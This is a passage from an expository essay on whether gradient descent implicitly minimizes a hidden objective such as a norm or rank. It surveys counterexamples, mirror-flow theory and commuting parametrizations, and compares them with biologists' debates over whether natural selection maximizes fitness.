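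But if the case for the action rests on Feynman's point that the other paths contribute to the result, it doesn't carry over to the norm. A least-squares run from the origin never visits the other zero-loss solutions, and they don't affect where it goes.

### Maynard Smith on testing optimality

Biologists had to answer a similar charge, that optimization theory is untestable because a determined theorist can always find something that an organism maximizes. In a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, John Maynard Smith replied that biologists who test an optimality model are testing its specific assumptions about the constraints on the organism, the quantity that selection favours and the way the trait is inherited, not the general proposition that nature optimizes. On this account, the five-minute difference between Parker's prediction for the dung flies and their actual behaviour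 is a reason to look for a missing constraint or a wrong criterion.

The reply is a better defense of individual models than of adaptationism. Orzack and Sober write in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that it has remained unclear how adaptationism itself can be tested and how tests of specific models bear on it. Potochnik prefers to separate optimality models from adaptationism, so that the models remain useful whether or not adaptationism is true.

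The general proposition that training a neural network minimizes something can't be tested, because the 0-or-1 penalty guarantees that it is true of any deterministic training procedure. More specific claims can be tested. For example, the claim that training always finds the max-margin classifier is false for Adam, as Soudry and colleagues found, and for losses with polynomial tails.

After such a failure, a theorist could propose a new R, much as biologists proposed a new story about the bluebirds. But because the update rule is known, a theorist can derive R from it instead of fitting R to the results. The sceptic treats this derivation as proof that R adds nothing, but it also keeps R from being an after-the-fact story. Sometimes there is no useful R to derive. For a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, Shamir and Vardi proved that no function of the weights can serve as R unless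 it is constant everywhere except possibly at the origin.

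## The view that in general no hidden objective exists

Critics who say that a hidden objective only relabels the dynamics accept that the objective exists. A stronger objection is that for many models no such objective exists. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved results supporting this objection. Their models are tiny by practical standards, and most of the proofs rely on a simple consistency test that economists had long applied to consumers.

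### A test of consistency

Suppose a shopper who can afford either a basket of apples or a basket of pears buys the apples. A week later, at different prices, the shopper can again afford either basket but buys the pears. If the shopper has a fixed ranking of baskets and always buys the best one within budget, the first purchase shows that apples rank at least as high as pears, and the second shows the reverse. So either the two baskets tie or the shopper isn't choosing by a fixed ranking. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists should reason from observable choices like these rather than from unobservable satisfaction, an approach now called revealed preference. The test also covers longer cycles, such as apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. If a finite list of choices contains no reversal or cycle, one can always construct a ranking that fits it.

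In training, the options are the zero-loss solutions for a data set, and the choice is the solution where training ends. A data-independent regularizer ranks these solutions the same way whatever the data. We can therefore test for one by keeping the starting point fixed, changing the data and checking whether the ranking of any two solutions reverses.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, found one in a network with two weights, w and a, whose output for an input x is

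a / (1 + e^(−wx)).

There are two data sets with one example each. In the first, the input is 1 and the target is 1. In the second, the input is 12.307 and the target is 1.4. Each data set has a curve of zero-loss solutions, and the two curves cross at roughly (w, a) = (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40), so both points fit both data sets. From the start (0.922, 2.868), gradient flow goes to (0.08, 1.92) on the first data set and to (0.92, 1.40) on the second. The endpoints differ because, with an input as large as 12.307, the exponential is practically zero and small changes in w hardly affect the output. Training on the second data set therefore lowers a and leaves w almost unchanged, while training on the first lowers both.

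No function R can be strictly lowest at the selected solution in both cases, but R could have the same value at the two points. Economists face the same problem, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets can never be inconsistent, and they usually solve it by assuming that people prefer more to less. Zhang and colleagues instead define two kinds of characterization. R characterizes training fully if the selected solution is always its only minimum among the zero-loss solutions, and weakly if the selected solution is always one of those minima. Their example rules out a full characterization but allows many weak ones, since R has to be equal only at the two points and can vary everywhere else.

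To force more ties, they built activation functions piece by piece so that a chain of overlapping data sets links infinitely many solutions. With such an activation, any smooth R that depends only on the difference between the final and starting weights must be constant. Nobody would use these activations in practice. For common activations in two-weight models, they proved that overlaps are harder to find. Apart from exceptional cases, two slightly different data sets that share one solution don't share a second one nearby.

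They also found a test that needs only one shared solution. The test replaces the output above with a·ln(1 + e^(wx)) and starts training from (0.3, 1). For every nonzero input x, there is a target for which training ends at (0.3, −1), but the curve of zero-loss solutions passes through that point at an angle that depends on x. A hidden objective R would have to be lowest there along each curve, so its slope along each curve would be zero at that point. Since the curves cross at an angle, the whole gradient of R would have to be zero there. The squared distance from the start, which is the right hidden objective for least squares, fails this test because its gradient at that point is (0, −4). The construction also works for networks with many hidden neurons, though still with one training example at a time.

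### One ReLU neuron and three examples

Shamir and Vardi needed no special activation. Their model is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. The training data are:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples require w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. If γ is positive, the third requires only that w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0, so the zero-loss solutions are the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1. The size of γ doesn't change this set, but it does affect where training ends. From the origin, gradient flow reaches s = 0 when γ = 0, about −0.04 when γ = 1, about −0.11 when γ = 2 and about −0.21 when γ = 5.

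This happens because the first two examples initially push w₂ up, although it has to finish at −1. While w₂ + w₃ is positive, the neuron's output on the third example is too high, and correcting this error pushes both w₂ and w₃ down. Once the sum falls to zero, the neuron is inactive on the third example, which then has no further influence. The other two inputs have a zero in the third place, so w₃ stops changing. A larger γ makes the third example's push stronger and leaves w₃ lower.

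Training here is like a shopper who buys different baskets from the same selection at the same prices. Any R that training minimizes must therefore be equally low at all these endpoints, including (5, −1, 0).

Shamir and Vardi derived all the other ties from this one. Rotating the three inputs rotates the endpoint, and multiplying the targets by a positive number multiplies the endpoint by the same number. So a sideways step from any nonzero point w, at right angles to w and about 0.8% of w's length, leaves R unchanged. Two nearby points at the same distance from the origin can reach a common third point in this way, so R can depend only on the distance. Each sideways step also leads slightly farther out, and roughly 20,000 steps double the distance without changing R. R can't vary in between either, because (5, −1, 0) has to be the lowest point along its half-line of solutions. R must therefore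 be constant everywhere except possibly at the origin.

They reached nearly the same conclusion for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and an output weight v. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so layers that start near zero end up nearly equal in size, and R can encode this balance but nothing else. The proof uses an assumption about the endpoints that they checked only by simulation. Since larger two-layer networks include this one as a special case, they argue that no R for two-layer networks in general can amount to a preference for small norms or sparsity.

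### How much an approximate objective explains

The same paper also contains a positive result. If training a ReLU neuron from the origin reaches zero loss, the norm of the final weights is at most twice the smallest norm of any zero-loss solution. Let w* be the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. For any activation that never decreases, gradient flow never moves the weights farther from w*. The weights start at distance ‖w*‖ from w*, so they end within ‖w*‖ of w* and hence within 2‖w*‖ of the origin.

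In the three-example data set, the final norm is much closer to the minimum than this bound guarantees. Even when γ = 5, it is less than 0.1% above the minimum. Minimizing the norm therefore predicts the size of the weights very well, but it can't explain why s ends at −0.21 instead of 0.

Following Dauber and colleagues, we can measure how much is left unexplained by the size of the competitive set. This set contains the weights that match or beat the trained ones on both the loss and R. In the linear model with input (1, 2) and target 5, trained from the origin, the set contains only (1, 2) when R is the norm. For the ReLU neuron with γ = 5, the same R leaves a short segment, with s between −0.21 and 0.21. If we knew only that the norm is within a factor of 2 of the minimum, s could be anywhere from about −8.8 to 1.

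Dauber and colleagues consider this set too large if, for some convex learning problem, it has at least a 10% chance of containing weights that fit the sample perfectly but do badly on new data. The problem doesn't have to be the one used for training. They adopted this demanding standard so that any success would be due to R and not to some helpful feature of the original problem.

They study problems in which the loss on each example is convex. One of their losses is half the squared distance from the weights to the set of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, measured with the matrix whose rows are (1, ½) and (½, 1). By ordinary distance, the solution nearest the origin is (0, 1), but gradient flow from the origin drifts to the right before it goes straight up, and ends at about (0.19, 1). If we use ordinary distance in the loss and let α be any number, it ends at (0, 1). Both points have zero loss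 in both problems, so this is another reversal. By rotating and adjusting this construction, they prove that for every R that meets some mild conditions, there is a convex problem where training ends at a solution that is worse on R than another solution and no better on the loss.

R might still work if we tailor it to the distribution of the data. Dauber and colleagues tested this with a problem in which each example concerns a random handful of pairs of parameters and includes a coin flip for each pair. The flip decides which of two ways the pair moves, but both resulting positions have the same loss whichever way the coin landed. The final weights therefore largely reflect the coin flips. For any R, there is at least a 10% chance that the competitive set is too large by their standard. This result requires the number of parameters to grow in proportion to the number of examples, because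 with enough examples per parameter, any set of weights of limited size meets their standard.

Stochastic gradient descent nevertheless learns these problems. A standard theorem guarantees that after T examples, its expected loss on new data is within a multiple of 1/√T of the best possible, and the proof doesn't involve any hidden objective. A training method can therefore do well on new data even if no R accounts for its success, so the success of neural networks is not strong evidence that a hidden objective exists.

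One can reply that nobody should expect a single function to work for every convex loss. Razin and Cohen (2020) make this point in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* and attribute implicit regularization to the combination of a training method and a model. Their own counterexample concerns a model that researchers had used for years as a test case.

### Norms that grow without bound

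The task is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table from those we can see. The model writes the table as a product of two or more matrices and trains their entries by gradient descent from a start near zero. In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that this leads to the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that adds up its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Razin and Cohen disproved the general hope behind this conjecture with a two-by-two table:

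| | |
|---|---|
| ? | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Any number in the empty cell fits the data. The nuclear norm is smallest when that number is 0, and minimizing any other norm keeps it within a bounded range.

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product of the entries on the other. With x in the empty cell, the determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x. But if the factors start out balanced in size, gradient flow on them never changes the sign of the determinant. A determinant that starts positive therefore stays positive, so training can never reach an exact solution.

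It can still bring the loss as close to zero as we like. To keep the determinant positive, x times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two. As that entry approaches 0 and the other two approach 1, x has to grow without limit. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, x must be above 8 when the loss is 0.005 and above 98 when it is 0.00005. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero.

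For most of the usual ways of choosing a random start, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the start is. If the determinant is negative, the theorem does not apply. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does go to zero for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and they observed the same in simulations of other cases.

The example doesn't depend on an exact zero in the corner. If that entry is 0.1, the determinant of an exact solution is 0.1x − 1. When the determinant starts positive, x therefore has to finish at 10 or more, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.1.

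Razin and Cohen propose low rank as a better description. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and in the example with 0.1, x = 10 gives a matrix of rank 1. In the original example all exact solutions have rank 2, but they get closer to rank 1 as x grows. At x = 100 the nearest matrix of rank 1 is only about 0.01 away. Training therefore approaches the lowest rank instead of minimizing any norm. This helps defenders of hidden objectives, but not those who claim that training ends at an optimum, because in this example a larger x always gives a better solution, so no optimum exists.

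### Does low rank do better?

The evidence for low rank as a hidden objective is mixed. Razin and Cohen saw the same tendency toward low rank in experiments with tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) adds a theoretical account of it. The tensor models correspond to a kind of nonlinear network, but not to the ReLU networks in common use.

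*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2023) gives a counterexample to rank minimization using a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, trained on two examples with independent targets. A zero-loss solution whose first layer has rank 1 almost always exists. In this solution, each hidden neuron handles one example, and the two neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions. But if the angle between the examples is more than 90 degrees, gradient flow from a small initialization never ends at such a solution. Two examples drawn at random from a circle are more than 90 degrees apart half the time, so the counterexample is hard to dismiss as rare. The endpoints also needn't be close to rank 1. For examples 120 degrees apart, there is at least a 22% chance that the two weight vectors end up well apart in direction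 and similar in length.

Timor and colleagues also show that, in several settings, sufficiently deep ReLU networks with the smallest norm or largest margin have layers that are close to rank 1 on average. This would support the view that training favors low rank if training reliably found such solutions, but nobody has proved that it does for ReLU networks in general.

Even in matrix completion, the right description depends on which entries we can see. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call the visible entries connected if one can get from any of them to any other by moving between visible entries in the same row or column. One of their examples starts with this table:

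| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ? |
| 3 | ? | ? |
| ? | ? | 5 |

The 5 shares no row or column with the other visible entries. Training from a small initialization finds a completion with neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm. If we reveal a 4 in the central cell, the visible entries form two complete blocks, and training finds a completion with the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. If we then reveal a 6 in the bottom-left corner, all the visible entries are connected, and training finds a completion with the lowest rank but not the smallest nuclear norm.

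Bai and colleagues found this pattern consistently in their experiments, and proved the result about the nuclear norm for complete blocks. The visible entries in Razin and Cohen's table are connected, so its drift toward rank 1 fits the pattern too. Here the hidden objective depends on the data only through the positions of the visible entries, which anyone can check before training. That makes it much more useful than the 0-or-1 penalty. No such rule is available yet for tables that are disconnected but don't form complete blocks.

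### Margins that stop short

A model can also have a natural hidden objective that training improves but doesn't optimize. Lyu and Li left open whether a homogeneous network that converges to a stationary point of the margin problem has the largest possible margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that this point may not even be a local optimum.

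Their example has two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class, and two hidden ReLU neurons. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second neuron then has a gradient of zero and never changes, so the first has to classify both inputs on its own. Its weight vector turns toward (0, 1), which is nearly perpendicular to both inputs, so it needs large weights to produce a large output. The normalized margin approaches 0.125. If each neuron handled one input, the margin would be 0.258. Some networks arbitrarily close to the one that training approaches also have a larger normalized margin, because their second neuron contributes a little to the output, but gradient flow cannot activate that neuron.

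The failure still occurs if the inputs change slightly, and Vardi and colleagues point out that it happens with positive probability from a random start. For these inputs, the probability is only about 0.6% if the weight vectors start in random directions and the output weights have random signs. We can make the shortfall as large as we like by bringing the inputs closer to pointing in opposite directions, but when the shortfall is ten times as large, starts that lead to the failure are about a hundred times rarer.

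Another of their examples depends on an even more special start. The model's output on the single training input, (1, 2), is a₁b₁ + 2a₂b₂, and training starts with a₂ = b₂ = 0. Those two weights then stay at zero throughout training, although fitting the data with them alone would take only half the squared norm needed with a₁ and b₁ alone. A random start would practically never set both a₂ and b₂ to exactly zero.

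Training does reach an optimum in several cases. Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the largest margin. A two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local optimum if every hidden neuron in the limiting network receives a nonzero input on every example. This guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which share weights.

### Contrived cases and typical data

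The impossibility proofs concern functions that would have to work for every data set, so a single counterexample is enough to rule one out. As Timor and colleagues note about the ReLU neuron, training may still minimize some objective on most data sets. Shamir and Vardi themselves suggest looking for an objective that holds only approximately or one that depends on the data in some simple way.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, made progress on both. They studied one or two ReLU neurons with squared error and random inputs, where the input dimension d is much larger than the square of the number of examples, n. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples interfere with one another much less than in the three-example data set. (Earlier work had shown that when the inputs are exactly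 perpendicular, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks ends at the minimum-norm solution.) If a single positive neuron starts with small weights and is active on every example, it stays active on those with positive targets and becomes inactive on those with negative targets.

With high probability, gradient descent then ends at the solution nearest to the weights after the first step, among all weights that fit the positive targets. The distance from those first-step weights is an exact hidden objective of a familiar kind. It depends on the data, because the first step does, but we can write it down after only that step.

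They also compared the endpoint with the minimum-norm solution. The two coincide if all targets are positive. Otherwise, they differ by an amount of order √(n/d) if the inputs have unit variance in every direction and a fixed share of the targets is negative. This gap shrinks as the dimension grows, but in such data the minimum-norm weights shrink at the same rate, so the gap doesn't vanish as a fraction of their length. The starting weights also matter, because if the neuron is inactive at first on an example with a positive target, it can stay inactive on that example, and training then never reaches the lowest loss.

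Other researchers continue to use the norm despite the counterexamples. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) acknowledge in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that training doesn't always minimize the norm, but they consider it close enough to implicit regularization to be worth studying. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) instead estimates the regularizer from the training dynamics, within a family of functions that may depend on the data.

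Both replies reduce what a hidden objective can explain. An approximate objective can explain why the final weights are small, just as Parker's prediction of 41 minutes explains why dung flies don't copulate for two hours. But it can't distinguish solutions that differ by less than its error, and breaking ties was the reason for introducing a hidden objective. An objective that depends on the data can break those ties, but only if someone states in advance how it depends on the data. Bai and colleagues do this with the pattern of visible entries, and Lai and colleagues with the first training step.

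## The view that hidden objectives exist only under stated conditions

Least squares has an exact hidden objective, but a single ReLU neuron provably has none. The middle position is that the existence of a hidden objective depends on the combination of model, parametrization, starting point and training procedure, so anyone who claims one must show that the combination qualifies. Mathematicians have found a condition that covers a family of linear models. Biologists have looked for similar conditions for much longer, because natural selection raises fitness in some models and lowers it in others.

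### The same functions, encoded differently

In the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5, training w₁ and w₂ from zero ends at (1, 2). Suppose the code instead stores two numbers u₁ and u₂ and computes w₁ = 3u₁ and w₂ = u₂. Every pair of weights is still available, so the model can represent the same functions, but its output is now 3u₁ + 2u₂, and every gradient step moves u along (3, 2). Training from zero now ends at u = (1.15, 0.77), which means w = (3.46, 0.77). On the new input (2, 1), this model returns 7.7, while the model trained directly on w returns 4.

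Measured in u, training still ends at the solution with the smallest norm. Measured in w, that solution minimizes w₁²/9 + w₂². The new encoding has the same effect as multiplying the steps of w₁ by nine, because the gradient for u₁ is three times the gradient for w₁, and any change in u₁ changes w₁ by three times as much.

"The smallest function that fits the data" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the function is encoded. In the terms of an optimality model, changing the encoding changes the criterion but not the options.

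### Mirror flow and its potential

The rescaled model is a simple case of a general pattern. Let x be the list of stored numbers, let w = G(x) be the weights they encode, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of G. When x follows gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w).

In the rescaled model, JJᵀ is a constant matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal. In other models it changes during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, ask when this is a mirror flow, meaning that some strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function R satisfies

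d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w).

In a mirror flow with potential R, the gradient of the loss changes ∇R(w), a function of the weights w, which in turn changes the weights. If R is ½‖w‖², then ∇R(w) is w, and the mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow. In general, the two equations agree when JJᵀ is the inverse of the Hessian of R.

The potential gives us a hidden objective, and the proof for least squares carries over almost unchanged. The gradient of the loss is still a weighted sum of the training inputs, so ∇R(w) always differs from its starting value by such a sum. Suppose training ends at a zero-loss solution w*. For any other zero-loss solution v, the difference v − w* is perpendicular to all the inputs, and so

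(∇R(w*) − ∇R(w₀))·(v − w*) = 0.

This is the condition for w* to minimize R(w) − ∇R(w₀)·w among the zero-loss solutions. Because R is strictly convex, w* is the only minimizer. If ∇R is zero at the start, training selects the zero-loss solution that minimizes R.

A mirror flow is also steepest descent on the loss, with the Hessian of R as the metric. This condition is hard to meet because the code fixes JJᵀ, and most matrices that vary from point to point are not the Hessian of any function.

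### When the order of the pushes makes no difference

Each weight wᵢ is a function Gᵢ of the stored numbers x, and the gradient ∇Gᵢ is the direction in which changing x raises wᵢ fastest. At every moment, training moves x along a combination of these gradients, in proportions that the loss determines. A parametrization is commuting if following ∇G₁ for a while and then ∇G₂ leads to the same x as following them in the reverse order. We can check this with the Lie bracket, which measured the effect of batch order in the modified loss and here must be zero for every pair of weights.

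Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow under a commuting parametrization is always a mirror flow, given some regularity conditions. In a commuting parametrization, the order of the pushes on the weights makes no difference, so the parameters x depend only on the total push each weight has received. If μ is the list of these totals, the weights are a function of μ. This function is the gradient of a convex function, so we can invert it and write μ = ∇R(w). Each total changes at the rate −∂L/∂wᵢ, which gives the mirror flow equation. The data and the loss determine the totals, but R depends only on the parametrization and the starting point, so the same R applies even if the loss changes partway through a run.

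Any parametrization in which each stored number affects only one weight commutes, including the rescaled model. Sharing a number between weights can break this. An example is the two-layer linear network with one hidden unit, where w₁ = ab₁ and w₂ = ab₂, starting at a = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. If we push w₁ for half a unit of time and then w₂ for the same time, the weights end at (3.07, 1.60), but in the reverse order they end at (3.07, 0.93). The order matters because pushing w₁ also raises a, which makes a later push on w₂ more effective. In a mirror flow, the same total push on each weight would give the same ∇R(w) and therefore the same weights, so this network has no potential that works for every loss.

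*Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* (2023) reports the same failure for a model in which a group of weights shares a factor. Li and colleagues also proved that matrix factorization in the form UUᵀ isn't a mirror flow in general, which is consistent with the problems that norm-based explanations had in matrix completion.

### The converse, and what remains open

Conversely, ordinary gradient flow can reproduce any mirror flow with a smooth potential, given a suitable commuting parametrization. The proof uses John Nash's theorem that any curved space fits inside a flat space of enough dimensions without changing the lengths of curves. So in principle, a designer could obtain a very wide range of hidden objectives just by changing how the weights are stored.

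Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proof gives no practical way to construct the parametrization. The parametrization also needs to commute only on the points that training can reach. In the natural examples they know of, each stored number affects a single weight, at least after a change of coordinates. They leave open whether a smooth commuting parametrization of another kind exists on a full open region.

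Commuting is sufficient for a mirror flow, but it has not been shown to be necessary in general. Li and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is necessary. If, for every starting point, a single potential works for every loss, including losses that change over time, then moving x along a Lie bracket must leave the weights unchanged to first order. This is weaker than commuting, which requires the brackets to be zero. Li and colleagues conjecture that the weaker condition is also sufficient, but have not proved it. If training from any start can reach only as many dimensions as there are weights, a parametrization that meets the weaker condition must also commute.

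A model without a mirror flow can still have a hidden objective. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (Vega, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer linear networks whose layers start balanced, which for one hidden unit means a² = b₁² + b₂². Following earlier work by Azulay and colleagues, it shows that the flow becomes a mirror flow with potential (2/3)‖w‖^(3/2) if we speed up the clock by a factor of ‖w‖^(1/2). Pushing in the two orders led to different endpoints because this clock ran at different speeds during equal pushes.

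Changing the speed doesn't change the route, so we can still predict the endpoint. With input (1, 2), target 5 and the start above, where w = (1, 0), the potential gives an endpoint of (2.31, 1.35), whereas training w directly from the same start gives (1.8, 1.6). Vega and colleagues also proved that training converges for a wide class of convex losses, while the earlier work had assumed convergence.

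The list of qualifying models is still growing. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) includes mirror flows whose potential varies over time. These can describe more training procedures, but a potential that changes during a run is a weaker kind of objective than a fixed one, much like the losses that Rosca and Deisenroth redefine at each step.

### How the starting scale chooses the norm

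In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every stored number affects one weight, so the parametrization commutes. If all the u's and v's start at the same positive value α, the weights start at zero whatever α is, and Li and colleagues' formula for the potential becomes

R(w) = ¼ Σᵢ [ wᵢ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) ].

When α is large, this is roughly a constant plus a multiple of Σwᵢ², the square of the usual norm, which mathematicians call the ℓ2 norm. When α is small, the dominant term is a multiple of Σ|wᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm tends to favour solutions in which many weights are zero. On the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the ℓ2 norm is smallest at (1, 2) and the ℓ1 norm at (0, 2.5). Minimizing R on that line gives the endpoints in between:

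| Starting value α | Weights at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

All four runs start from the same function, which returns zero for every input, and have the same functions available. They differ only in a number that has no effect on the initial outputs. Vega and colleagues note that small starts also slow training down.

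Saying that training favors small ℓ1 norms doesn't fully explain a sparse solution, because this is true only under certain conditions. With α = 10, training the same network on the same data favors small ℓ2 norms. A fuller explanation specifies the encoding and the initialization scale α, which also lets us predict that raising α will make the solution less sparse.

### Four claims about fitness

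Textbooks of behavioural ecology often take it for granted that natural selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that the two sides tend to run together:

| | At a stable equilibrium | Away from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
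| Mean fitness of the population | Mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of individuals | Every organism has the best feasible trait | Selection moves the population toward that state |

None of the four implies another, as Birch argues in *Fitness maximization*, a companion article. The difference between the columns also matters for training, as the contrast between least squares and deep homogeneous networks showed.

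Mean fitness rises until it reaches a maximum, as the textbooks assume, in models where a single gene affects fitness, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. If we drop any of these assumptions, the result no longer holds in general. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls under selection alone. It falls because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a variant that helped the parent can be harmful alongside different genes.

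Even when all the assumptions hold, the claims about individuals can fail. Suppose a gene has two variants, A and B, and the fitness of the three genotypes is 0.9 for AA, 1 for AB and 0.2 for BB. The sickle-cell gene follows this pattern where malaria is common, since one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria and two copies cause anaemia. If p is the frequency of A, the average fitness of a copy of A is 0.9p + (1 − p), and that of a copy of B is p + 0.2(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 8/9, or 0.889, and the frequencies settle there. Mean fitness is

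1 − 0.1p² − 0.8(1 − p)²,

which peaks at the same point, with a value of 0.911.

At this equilibrium 79% of newborns are AA, 20% are AB and 1% are BB. AB, the fittest type, never takes over because on average only half the offspring of two AB parents are AB. Mean fitness is at its highest among the states that random mating allows. This is a real maximum, but where it lies depends heavily on the constraint of random mating.

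A population can sometimes escape such a constraint. For example, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop where every organism does the best it can given what the others do. Whether real populations get that far depends on the supply of mutations and on how long the environment stays the same. Training has no equivalent, because the parametrization stays fixed during a run. A two-layer network can't acquire a commuting parametrization through training, although an engineer can give it a different parametrization before the next run.

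### Theorems without conditions

There have been two famous attempts to connect selection with maximization without such restrictive conditions. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, equates the rate at which fitness increases with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation due to genes acting separately. Moran's model shows that mean fitness can fall, although the theorem seems to rule this out because a variance is never negative.

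In 1972 George Price found an interpretation under which the theorem is exactly true, but it covers only the part of the change that we calculate by holding each variant's average effect on fitness at its current value. In the example with A and B, suppose that p is 0.5 and mating is random. Mean fitness is then 0.775 and the additive variance is 0.061. In the version of the theorem for separate generations, the increase is the variance divided by mean fitness, which is 0.079. The actual increase by the next generation is 0.068, because the advantage of A shrinks as A spreads and the theorem leaves this out.

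Here the partial change and the total change have the same sign, but they can also have opposite signs. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, give formulas for a mutant that affects its neighbours. Suppose the mutant raises its bearer's fecundity by 10% of the baseline and lowers an unrelated neighbour's by 30%. The mutant spreads, because carriers and non-carriers suffer equally from their neighbours. Once everybody carries it, fecundity is 20% lower than before.

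Birch denies that Fisher's partial change is the part due to natural selection. Selection changes the gene frequencies, which change the average effects, so the omitted part is due to selection too. One can reply that selection would always raise fitness if the average effects stayed constant, but in many populations it can't act without changing them. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, find this useful because Fisher's theorem identifies the condition under which selection would maximize mean fitness. Constant average effects loosely resemble a commuting parametrization, in that one change doesn't alter the effect of another, but nobody has derived either condition from the other.

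Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project concerns individuals rather than averages. Grafen proved several links between changes in gene frequency and optimal behaviour. One is that if no conceivable heritable difference would change in frequency, and no feasible trait would spread if it appeared, every organism has the best feasible trait.

The numbers for A and B illustrate Birch's difficulty with this. A population made up entirely of AB meets Grafen's criterion, because everyone has fitness 1 and no available trait is better. In the next generation, a quarter of newborns are AA and a quarter are BB, so mean fitness drops to 0.775. The population is stable at p = 0.889, but there it fails the criterion because its members differ in fitness. Okasha and Paternotte add that the links would still hold in a world where genetic constraints always kept the best type from spreading, so the links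 can't justify the ecologists' assumption that such cases are rare.

Birch is more sympathetic in the companion article, suggesting that Grafen may simply have chosen an unusual definition of equilibrium, under which the claim about individuals is true. It remains uncertain whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria. The same problem can arise in machine learning when a theorem characterizes the endpoint of training only if training converges. Li and colleagues proved that it does converge for a class of commuting parametrizations.

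### An objective that follows from the dynamics

When fitness itself isn't maximized, a biologist can often construct something else that is. Lehmann and Rousset do this for a model of altruism in which an individual sacrifices itself with probability z and otherwise benefits from neighbours who do. Its fecundity is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where z′ is the neighbours' probability of sacrifice and a is the size of the benefit. If r is the relatedness between neighbours, small mutations push the population uphill on the function

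ln(1 − z) + r ln(1 + az).

With a = 4 and r = ½, evolution stops at z = 1/6, where fecundity is 1.39 times the baseline. Fecundity would be 1.56 times the baseline at z = 3/8, but selection pushes the population away from that point.

Lehmann and Rousset accept that it is formally correct to say individuals behave as if they were maximizing this function, but they find the description unattractive because its terms have no clear biological meaning. The function matches fecundity or fitness only when the effects of different individuals' traits simply add up. Sceptics about hidden objectives make the same complaint, and it seems justified here, since the function comes from integrating the forces of selection that it is supposed to explain. The function still has some use because it gives the stopping point for any a and r.

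Birch concludes that looking for a universal principle may be a mistake. It would be better to start from a particular optimization problem, ask which mating systems, mutation rates and social structures lead selection to solve it, and then test whether those conditions held for a particular trait. Sceptics argue that selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions. If they are right, and a trait is close to optimal, those conditions may well have held in its past, and biologists can investigate whether they did. Until biologists have done so, Birch regards an optimality model as a source of hypotheses, not as knowledge of how the trait evolved.

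This advice is easier to follow for training than for evolution. Biologists have to infer conditions that held long ago, while anyone with the code can compute the Lie brackets before training starts. For most networks in use, the check would fail because their layers multiply one another's weights, as a and b did above. ReLU networks are also nonlinear in their inputs, so the theorem about zero-loss solutions doesn't apply to them directly. A claim that training minimizes R in such networks needs its own proof or evidence.

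### Fitness combined with entropy

The biological examples so far have left out chance. In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread by luck, so mean fitness is not guaranteed to rise even in the simplest models. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, restored an objective through an exact analogy with thermodynamics.

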